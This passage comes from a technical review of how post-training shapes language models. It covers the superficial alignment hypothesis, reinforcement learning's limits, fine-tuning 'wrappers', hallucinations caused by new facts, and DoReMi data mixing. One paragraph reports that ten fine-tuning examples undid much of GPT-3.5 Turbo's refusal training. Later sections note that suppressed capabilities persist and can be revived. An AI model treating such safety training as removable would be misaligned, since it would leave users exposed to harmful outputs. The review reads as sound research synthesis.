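Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised parameters, the best program they found for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained parameters, the best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits. The pretrained model's best score on IFEval required about 25 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved either score. Since the script alone takes up much of those 10,000 bits, the post-trained model needed almost no further correction.

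All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score after pretraining. That is the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program evidently stored a complete fine-tuned copy. The mathematics dataset compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the same training run should, in principle, produce the same copy while being less than a thousandth as long.

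Another weakness of the comparison between stages is that the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the fall in program length. The researchers acknowledge this and added two tasks, translation and logical inference with explanations, to separate the effect. In most of their experiments, the pretrained versions also came from before midtraining, a stage rich in mathematics and instructions. If that is also true of this comparison, some of the change they credit to post-training happened during midtraining.

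Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, the best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program that the researchers built for the pretrained model came close to the higher figures. The hypothesis fits well with post-training shortening the path to scores the pretrained model could already reach, but less well with it producing scores that were previously out of reach.

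### Reachable and usable

Program length does not measure how hard a program is to find. A safe with a ten-digit combination can be opened with about 33 bits of information, but someone who does not know the combination may have to try ten billion possibilities before they can use what is inside.

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. For example, the mathematics adapters came from training on up to 395,000 examples, but only the resulting parameters count. The definition also sets no limit on how long a program may run. A capability that no ordinary user will ever see can therefore still have a short program.

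A model meets the stricter condition, "already usable", if it does the task when asked in the normal way. By this standard, Olmo 3 could do school mathematics reliably only after post-training, even though a very short program made the base model do so. The more precise answer about LIMA is that its thousand examples made usable the capabilities that were already within easy reach, which was a real change for the user.

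The distinction between adding a capability and bringing it out also applies to capabilities that developers try to suppress. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used only ten examples to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training to refuse harmful requests. That training had made harmful answers harder to get, but a little fine-tuning could still bring them out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much releasing a model's parameters would help someone carry out a dangerous task.

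### More examples, higher scores

Critics of the hypothesis have mostly looked at tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models from several families on increasing numbers of examples. Scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising, roughly as a power law in the number of examples. A few examples were enough to give the answers the right style, but the highest scores required more.

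They also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples from the task itself, either GSM8K or SubQA, a set of questions that need several facts. The task's own examples led to much higher scores. This suggests that a thousand examples can improve a model's mathematics a great deal when they are about mathematics.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions, most of them mathematical, with long worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. LIMA also used 1,000 examples, but the Qwen model had already had instruction tuning, and a stronger model had written the solutions.

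Lambert makes a related criticism in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), agreeing that post-training largely draws on what is already in the base model but objecting to treating it as a matter of style that a few examples can teach. Developers get large gains from post-training by using much more data and compute than LIMA did.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics assume a capable model must reach its best score quickly. In their definition the length depends on the target δ, so reaching 72% may take half a kilobyte while the last few points take an enormous amount of information. This is a fair answer to the rising curves, and their own results for Olmo 3 32B have this shape, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. They report the whole curve because they found no principled way to decide which length counts as small or which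 score as high. Supporters and critics can therefore both cite the same curve, since it has a steep beginning and a long tail.

A second criticism concerns the kind of change fine-tuning makes. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining only its output layer, which turns internal activations into token scores. Retraining that layer was enough for some changes of style, but not for good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. They concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning involves more than superficial knowledge.

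Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the same method on Olmo 3 7B and found that it produced longer, less accurate programs than their own best ones. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single layer can extract it. Their test shows that Chen and colleagues chose a poor way to find short programs, but Chen and colleagues were asking a different question. A short prompt can change the computation in every layer of a model, so a correction that takes few bits may still have deep effects. Finding out what fine-tuning changes inside the network requires a different kind of experiment, which the next case describes.

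### Equal loss, unequal capability

In December 2026, as part of a debate about regulation, Anthropic published figures that bear directly on the claim that models learn almost everything in pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

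The next table shows how much this can matter, using figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
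| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. OpenAI uses a fixed set of text from its own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The capability scores also differ from Epoch's public ones, because Anthropic added many internal tests. For a rough sense of scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the public index.

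The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining still helped, but it scored 12 points below o3.

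These numbers are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis as LIMA stated it. If later training only selected among formats, models with nearly the same loss should have nearly the same capabilities. The numbers are less of a problem for the version based on task complexity, because the index measures what a model does in normal use. A short program might in theory bring GPT-4o up to o3's level, though nobody has published one. o1 and o3 also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage is extra computation on each question, which reinforcement learning taught them to use well.

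A broader trend supports the same conclusion. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The blogger thinks the most likely reason is that the two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. Others attribute the later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development.

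Pretraining has also sped up since then. According to Cotra and her co-authors, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures for o1 and o3 therefore come from a period when loss was changing slowly, and pretraining may account for more of the gains in newer models.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds anything new, researchers often give a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

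1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 2 of them with one attempt per problem, and about 99 with 256 attempts per problem. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. The trained model solves about 54 problems with one attempt per problem, but never more than 60, however many attempts it gets.

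Yue, Chen and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions did widen that range.

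With enough attempts, a model may also guess the right answer, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

But solving a problem once in 256 attempts is a weak form of capability. Somebody has to recognise the right attempt, and picking one out of 256 takes 8 bits for every new problem. A program for the whole task cannot store those bits in advance, because it has to work on problems it has never seen. So a high success rate over many attempts does not show that a short program, in Vergara-Browne's sense, exists or that the model is usable.

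*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion after much longer training. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but regularly updated its reference model to a more recent version, so the penalty no longer tied training to the original probabilities. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

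The two results are easier to reconcile than one would expect from their titles, because a model can learn the steps of a long solution separately. Short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while long training on unfamiliar puzzles gives the model time to combine steps into sequences it would almost never have produced before. Whether this is a new capability depends on how rare a solution must be before we count it as absent.

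In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du argue that base models need no reward at all. They sampled from a base model in a way that favours answers with a high probability as a whole under that model. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, this nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes did better. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no such benefit on AIME, so the method probably works best where the base model already tends to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

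*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result on the amount of information involved. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters, changing only 13 numbers. With this 26-byte correction, the model reached 91% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 models were already strong at school mathematics, so the result can't be applied directly to harder problems. Finding the 13 numbers still required the model to write and check many solutions.

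Supervised fine-tuning needed a correction 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same score, probably because the model also has to learn the wording and layout of the worked solutions. A reward for the correct final answer carries much less information, but nearly all of it is about whether the mathematics was right.

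## Fine-tuning models whose capabilities are known in advance

LIMA's thousand examples changed how a model answers, but test scores and program lengths cannot show what changed inside it. This is hard to find out in a large language model because nobody has a complete list of what the base model could do. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning small models whose capabilities they had chosen themselves. They found that fine-tuning usually leaves an old capability in place and adds a small, local change on top of it, which they call a wrapper.

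### Counting one letter, then another

In the researchers' main task, a model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. The model can already count a's, and they fine-tune it to count b's. They build such models in two ways.

One experiment used Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The program marks every "a" in its input string and counts the marks. The compiled model can therefore count a's without any training, and the researchers know which part of the network does each step.

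The other model was a transformer with about 3 million parameters that learned to count from examples, as a language model would. The example strings came from an artificial grammar. It starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with two or three others, following randomly chosen rules, until only the letters a, b and c remain. Markers before each string specified the task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters. The researchers also controlled how often the tasks concerned each letter. In one version of pretraining, 99.9% of the tasks concerned a and 0.1% concerned b. In another, 50% concerned a and 30% concerned b.

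They then planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. In some of the strings, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. The string "c a b a b b" has two a's and three b's, so a model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. On "b a b b c b", which has one a and four b's, the same method gives two. If f(x) is the old capability, counting a's, the shortcut is

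g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1

and g is the wrapper. Strings without the shortcut show whether a model has learned to count b's or only to adjust its count of a's. These are results for the Tracr model, where the two letters' counts also differed by a fixed amount:

| Learning rate | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
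| 0.1 | 90% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 98.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 90.9% | 2.3% |

When every string allowed the shortcut, the model relied on it even at the highest learning rate. At the lowest rate in the table, the model relied on the shortcut when only half of the strings allowed it.

### Three tests for a lost capability

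In the grammar models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining, accuracy at counting a's collapsed soon after fine-tuning began. From the models' answers alone, it looked as if fine-tuning had erased the old capability, so Jain and colleagues checked by pruning, probing and retraining the models.

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero. To choose which, the researchers computed the loss L on the old task and used the approximation

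L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

Removing the weights with the largest w · ∂L/∂w should help the old task most. In the grammar models, pruning removed whole neurons (rows of a weight matrix). After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, these models recovered the ability to count a's when 5 to 15 neurons were removed, but they got worse at counting b's. In a Tracr model fine-tuned on shortcut data, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points. The pruned model still gave many different counts, so it was not just repeating one common answer.

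Pruning is unlikely to have taught the model to count, even though the search for these neurons used the right answers to the old task. A network of this size has roughly 10,000 neurons, so choosing 15 of them could add only about 160 bits of information.

A linear probe is a single layer trained separately to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. Jain and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of a's from the output of each block of the fine-tuned grammar models. The probes did about as well as on the pretrained model, except when models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network could still use it, so the retraining test is an important addition.

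For that test, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on counting a's. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining, but never a's, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate, so the advantage was large for models that had often counted b's and modest for the others.

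The capability survived even when the researchers tried to suppress it directly. They trained models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, and these models recovered about as quickly as the others. In another experiment, pretraining used three markers for the same counting task, but fine-tuning used only one. The model no longer counted a's with that marker, but it still did so perfectly with the other two, provided that counting b's had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed when the model counted a's without removing its ability to do so.

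### When wrappers did not form

A wrapper formed when the model could easily fit the new data using an old capability. A grammar model that had often counted b's in pretraining used that ability instead of learning a new one, even when the shortcut worked on most but not all of the fine-tuning strings.

The learning rate also affected whether the old capability could be revived. After fine-tuning at 0.01 without the shortcut, the Tracr model attended to b's but also still attended to a's. Retraining could revive the old capability in this model, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1.

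A second Tracr task showed more clearly how fine-tuning can damage a capability. The compiled model sorted the letters of a string in its first block and read off the fifth largest in its last. The researchers then fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the reading step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the sorting stayed intact and the model reached 89% to 97% accuracy on strings without a shortcut. At 0.001, fine-tuning distorted the sorting and accuracy was only 14% to 29%. At 0.1, fine-tuning also distorted the sorting, but the model had evidently found another way to do the task, since its accuracy was above 92% unless every training string had the shortcut.

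Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average, which they describe as common in practice.

### Stories without twists

To test a more realistic model, the researchers pretrained networks with 91 million parameters on children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Each story came with labels for features such as dialogue or a twist. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table gives the share of generated stories that a classifier judged to have a twist:

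| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with some of the stories labelled as having twists, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, with some of the stories labelled as having twists, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

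The first model still wrote many twists before retraining, so the two that began at 12% are fairer to compare with the control. They relearned faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on very few stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes also found almost as much information about twists as before fine-tuning.

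### Why the loss cannot tell

The training loss depends on a model's parameters only through the probabilities the model gives to the training tokens. A model that can no longer write twists and one that can but does not have the same loss if they give the same probabilities to every training story. Training on outputs can therefore change when a model uses a capability without removing it, and the loss does not show whether the capability is gone. Finding out requires testing the model on other inputs, examining its activations, or training it further. Jain and colleagues warn that later training, even on a seemingly unrelated task, can unintentionally undo an earlier correction.

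When a capability appears after fine-tuning, a lower loss does not show whether the model learned it or began to use a capability it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate these cases, which could make the superficial alignment hypothesis easier to test.

### Looking for wrappers in large models

Nobody plants the shortcut or knows the original program in a large language model, so the evidence is less direct. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) examines several fine-tuned versions of the same base model in the LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For abilities such as handling a particular language, the researchers marked the channels (individual components of the activations) that differed most from the base model. The marked channels were highly consistent across the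 LLaMA-2 versions and varied more in Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses and reweights existing channels. This fits the wrapper account, but some overlap is expected among models that started from the same parameters.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a measure of similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the weights also changed most in the last layers.

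Jain and colleagues also often found wrappers in the later half of their networks. But a large change is not necessarily important. Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned versions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this changed the MMLU score by only 0.001 to 0.003, or one to three questions in a thousand, which is too little to show which layers matter.

The researchers got a clearer result when they applied LoRA to only some of the layers, and it favoured the layers that had changed less. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% when they trained a segment just above the middle, compared with 28% when they trained all layers. Training only the last fifth worked poorly. A task such as mathematics may therefore benefit more from changes to the middle layers, even if ordinary fine-tuning makes its largest changes near the output.

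### Style is cheap and facts are expensive

Fine-tuning affects a base model's writing style and its knowledge differently. Zhang and Wu (2024) separated the two in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They trained GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts, and had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. For example, an abstract about a rare tumour became one about financial fraud with the same structure, a chatty version with the same facts, or an academic version with invented facts.

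For two sets of documents, A and B, that differ only in style, the model's relative preference for A is

log [p(A) / p(B)] ≈ loss on B − loss on A

The researchers tracked this difference during training, as well as the corresponding differences for topic and facts. Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on biomedical text and most of the deterioration on general web text. The model learned much of this shift from the first 1,000 to 10,000 documents, and the effect was strongest in a document's first ten tokens. Training a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters with LoRA shifted topic and style about as much as training all of them.

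The model learned facts slowly, and learning them required far more trainable parameters. A higher learning rate strengthened the shift in topic and style but did not help the model learn facts. Mixing in some Wikipedia text weakened the shift only a little.

The division between content and style is approximate, since a technical term belongs to both, and about 5% of ChatGPT's rewrites did not follow the instructions. Facts may also contribute little to the total loss because few tokens depend on them. A wrong drug name may be one token in an abstract of several hundred, but it may be the only one that matters to a doctor. Still, the difference in the number of parameters needed suggests that changing a model's style can take only a small adjustment to what it already does, while learning new facts requires it to store new information.

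### How new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its errors about facts it already knew increased linearly.

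Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known:

| Parameters trained | Training facts | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
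| All | Known only | none | 95.8% |
| All | Known and new | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | Known and new | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Training only these layers taught the model the question format, but it learned almost no new facts and forgot few old ones.

The researchers then invented place names and assigned each to a country. Some combined parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. The model learned both kinds perfectly, so a lack of storage space cannot explain the difference. At 10,000 places, the researchers also tried names with one or two parts replaced by code. The model forgot more about real places when its internal representations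 of the invented names were closer to those of real cities.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table that matches a subject's representation, k, with the direction of its answer, u. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by about

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece as well, because the two names have similar representations. A random code gives the same push toward Greece, but hardly any of it reaches Milan. The formula is an idealisation and correctly predicts the order of the results, though not their exact size.

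Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still hold some of the old facts but have trouble recalling them, much as the grammar models still held the count of a's. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports this possibility by tracing the errors to reduced attention to the key names in a question. Repeating old material during fine-tuning helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

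### Small changes with distant effects

If wrappers are small, it might seem safest to keep every change to the parameters small. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that this is not enough. They call an unintended change on other inputs spillover, and measure it as

S = ½ E‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

where E is the average over the inputs whose behaviour was meant to stay the same.

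We can see how spillover arises in a model with two parameters whose output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Suppose we want to raise the output for the input (1, 1) by 1. The smallest parameter change that achieves this adds 0.5 to each parameter. The output for (1, −1) does not change, but the output for (1, 0) rises by 0.5, and the output for (10, 0) rises by 5, even though (10, 0) is much farther from the input we trained on. Halving the parameter change would halve both the spillover and the correction.

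For larger models that are fine-tuned on a few examples with a squared-error loss, and whose parameters move only a little, the researchers prove a lower bound:

S ≥ c (γ r / σ)²

Here r is the size of the error that fine-tuning corrects, σ is the maximum sensitivity of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples to its parameters, and c is a constant. The overlap γ measures how strongly the parameter changes that fit those examples also affect the outputs on the other inputs. If γ and r are well above zero, some spillover is unavoidable under these conditions, however small the parameter change.

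In experiments on small artificial models, spillover rose with overlap and could be larger for more distant inputs. Penalizing parameter movement reduced that movement, but large overlaps still produced large spillover. The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues did not test language models.

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, several methods that restrict how the parameters change, including LoRA and a penalty on distance from an earlier copy, left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities kept that accuracy at 91% and barely reduced the learning of new facts. This penalty compares the model with a copy from early in fine-tuning, using a KL divergence like the one in InstructGPT's training.

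This penalty, like OpenAI's, measures changes only on the training inputs, and Kaplan and colleagues' test questions had the same form as their training questions. Penalising changes in output may therefore work best on inputs similar to those the developer thought to include. A fine-tuning dataset does not list the other behaviours that should stay the same.

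## DoReMi: changing the weight of whole sources during pretraining

Reweighting can correct a model earlier than fine-tuning, during pretraining. Developers mostly weight whole domains at that stage, because a corpus from 22 sources then needs only 22 numbers. The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus with 22 domains, came with weights that its makers chose by judgement. Google tuned the weights of the GLaM dataset by testing models on a set of tasks, which can require training thousands of models. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a small model to set the weights for a large one, without using any test task.

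### How a small model sets the weights

DoReMi first trains a reference model of 280 million parameters in the ordinary way, on the Pile's own mix of domains. It then trains a proxy model of the same size on batches drawn equally from all domains, adjusting the weight on each domain's loss at every step.

A domain's weight depends on its excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Weighting by raw loss would favour the noisiest domain, because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains. A high excess loss means the reference model learned to predict the text and the proxy has not yet. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss, or only the reference model's, they lost much of the benefit.

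If αₖ is the weight of domain k, λₖ its excess loss and η a step size, the update is

αₖ ← αₖ exp(η λₖ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(η λⱼ)

With three domains and η = 1, the value that Xie and colleagues used, one update looks like this:

| Domain | Old weight | Excess loss | exp(excess loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.553 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 1.492 | 0.448 | 0.36 |
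| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.244 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 1.244, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. Domain A loses weight because the proxy is closer to the reference model there than elsewhere. DoReMi then mixes in 0.1% of an equal weighting, so that no domain's weight falls to zero, and the proxy takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

If the excess losses never changed, domain B would hold 85% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, training on B lowers its excess loss, and weight shifts to other domains. DoReMi therefore averages the weights over the whole run. The large model then trains with an ordinary loss on a corpus sampled in these average proportions.

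DoReMi's update requires losses that are never negative, so DoReMi counts a token as zero wherever the proxy does better than the reference model. Suppose the proxy is worse by 0.6 on one token and better by 0.4 on the next. The true average difference is 0.1, but DoReMi records 0.3. A domain can therefore gain weight just because the two models' losses differ a lot on individual tokens.

Training against the worst-off domain in this way is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most of the mathematical guarantees for it cover only convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys. Their proof extends to a single artificial neuron, so the case for using DoReMi on a language model is based on experiments.

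### Results on the Pile

Xie and colleagues used the weights to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. These are some of the changes:

| Domain | The Pile's weight | DoReMi's weight | New weight ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 5.4 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 12 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 0.76 |
| Code (GitHub) | 4.3% | 1.8% | 0.42 |
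| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 0.16 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.03 |

Average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's own weights. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 of the 200,000 training steps, or 2.6 times faster. At that speed, a training run that cost $10 million would now cost $3.8 million, according to a blog post also titled *DoReMi* (Xie, 2023). This leaves out the two small models, which took 8% of the large model's compute. Counting them brings the cost to about $4.6 million and the speed-up to 2.2.

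The average loss across domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40, and loss fell in each of the 22 domains, including the preprints, whose weight had been cut by 97%. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs few examples of very predictable or nearly random text, while more text of medium difficulty helps it in every domain. They built a small artificial example in which this holds.

Four of the five tasks were sets of questions, mostly about facts, and the fifth was predicting the last word of a passage. None required mathematics or programming, although DoReMi had cut the weight of GitHub by more than half and that of a domain of mathematics exercises by nine tenths. The model predicted GitHub text better, but the accuracy gain does not show whether it could write code.

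The gain was smaller on GLaM, which has only eight domains. DoReMi's weights did no better than equal weights until the researchers trained a new reference model with DoReMi's weights and repeated the procedure. The weights from the second round performed as well as those Google had tuned on the test tasks.

A larger proxy did not always give better weights. The 8-billion-parameter model's average loss was 1.53 with weights from a proxy of 70 million parameters, 1.40 with a proxy of 280 million, and 1.54 with a proxy of a billion, which had favoured a different collection of web pages. The largest proxy was a poor language model, with a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.87 for an ordinary model of its size. All these weights gave a lower loss than the Pile's own, so a proxy evidently need not be a good model to produce good weights, and many different sets of weights may work well.

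### Attempts to use it elsewhere

Other researchers had less success. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that DoReMi's published weights "do not perform as published" when used to train a billion-parameter model on the Pile. Xie's team then supplied weights recomputed for these researchers' tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, compared with 256,000 in the original. Nobody could explain why the tokenizer should affect how much weight a source such as Wikipedia needs.

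*DoGE* (2023) reports a similar instability on a corpus of seven domains. DoReMi gave Common Crawl 27% of the weight with a 60-million-parameter proxy and 38% with slightly larger proxies. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares methods on Dolma, another open corpus, starting DoReMi from three different mixes. Whether compute or data was scarce, every version of DoReMi did worse than UniMax, a much simpler rule that spreads the weight as evenly as possible while limiting how often any source repeats.

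The most telling comparison comes from Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. They trained billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from the 17 domains of the Pile that are still public, and averaged their scores on 13 tests of common sense, reading and knowledge:

| Weights | Average score | Operations needed to find the weights |
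|---|---|---|
| The Pile's own | 45.75 | none |
| Web pages only | 47.83 | none |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 48.50 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |

DoReMi scored 2.19 points higher than the Pile's original weights, while training only on web pages scored 2.08 points higher. On these tests, nearly all of DoReMi's advantage could therefore have come from simply using more web text.

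Yuan and colleagues attribute the amount of compute DoReMi needs to its weights, which fluctuate throughout the run because nearly every batch contains text that is new to the proxy. In their method, a small network uses the current losses at each step to predict a probability distribution over possible weights. The method draws one set of weights from the distribution, trains the proxy on a batch in those proportions, and adjusts the network according to the effect on held-out web text. The final weights are the distribution's average. Finding them took 0.4 billion tokens with a proxy of only a million parameters.

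They gave web pages 59% and Wikipedia 31%, whereas DoReMi gave Wikipedia 7%. Despite this difference, the two mixes scored 0.56 points apart, and models of this size do little better than guessing on several of the 13 tests. The saving in compute is therefore better established than the gain in quality.

### Weighting the loss and leaving the sample alone

A developer can also weight the loss and leave the sample unchanged, as Li and colleagues did when they doubled the weight of mathematics. Their automatic rule, LARE (loss-adaptive reweighting under fixed exposure), gives domain i the weight

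wᵢ = ℓᵢ^(−1/2) / Σⱼ πⱼ ℓⱼ^(−1/2)

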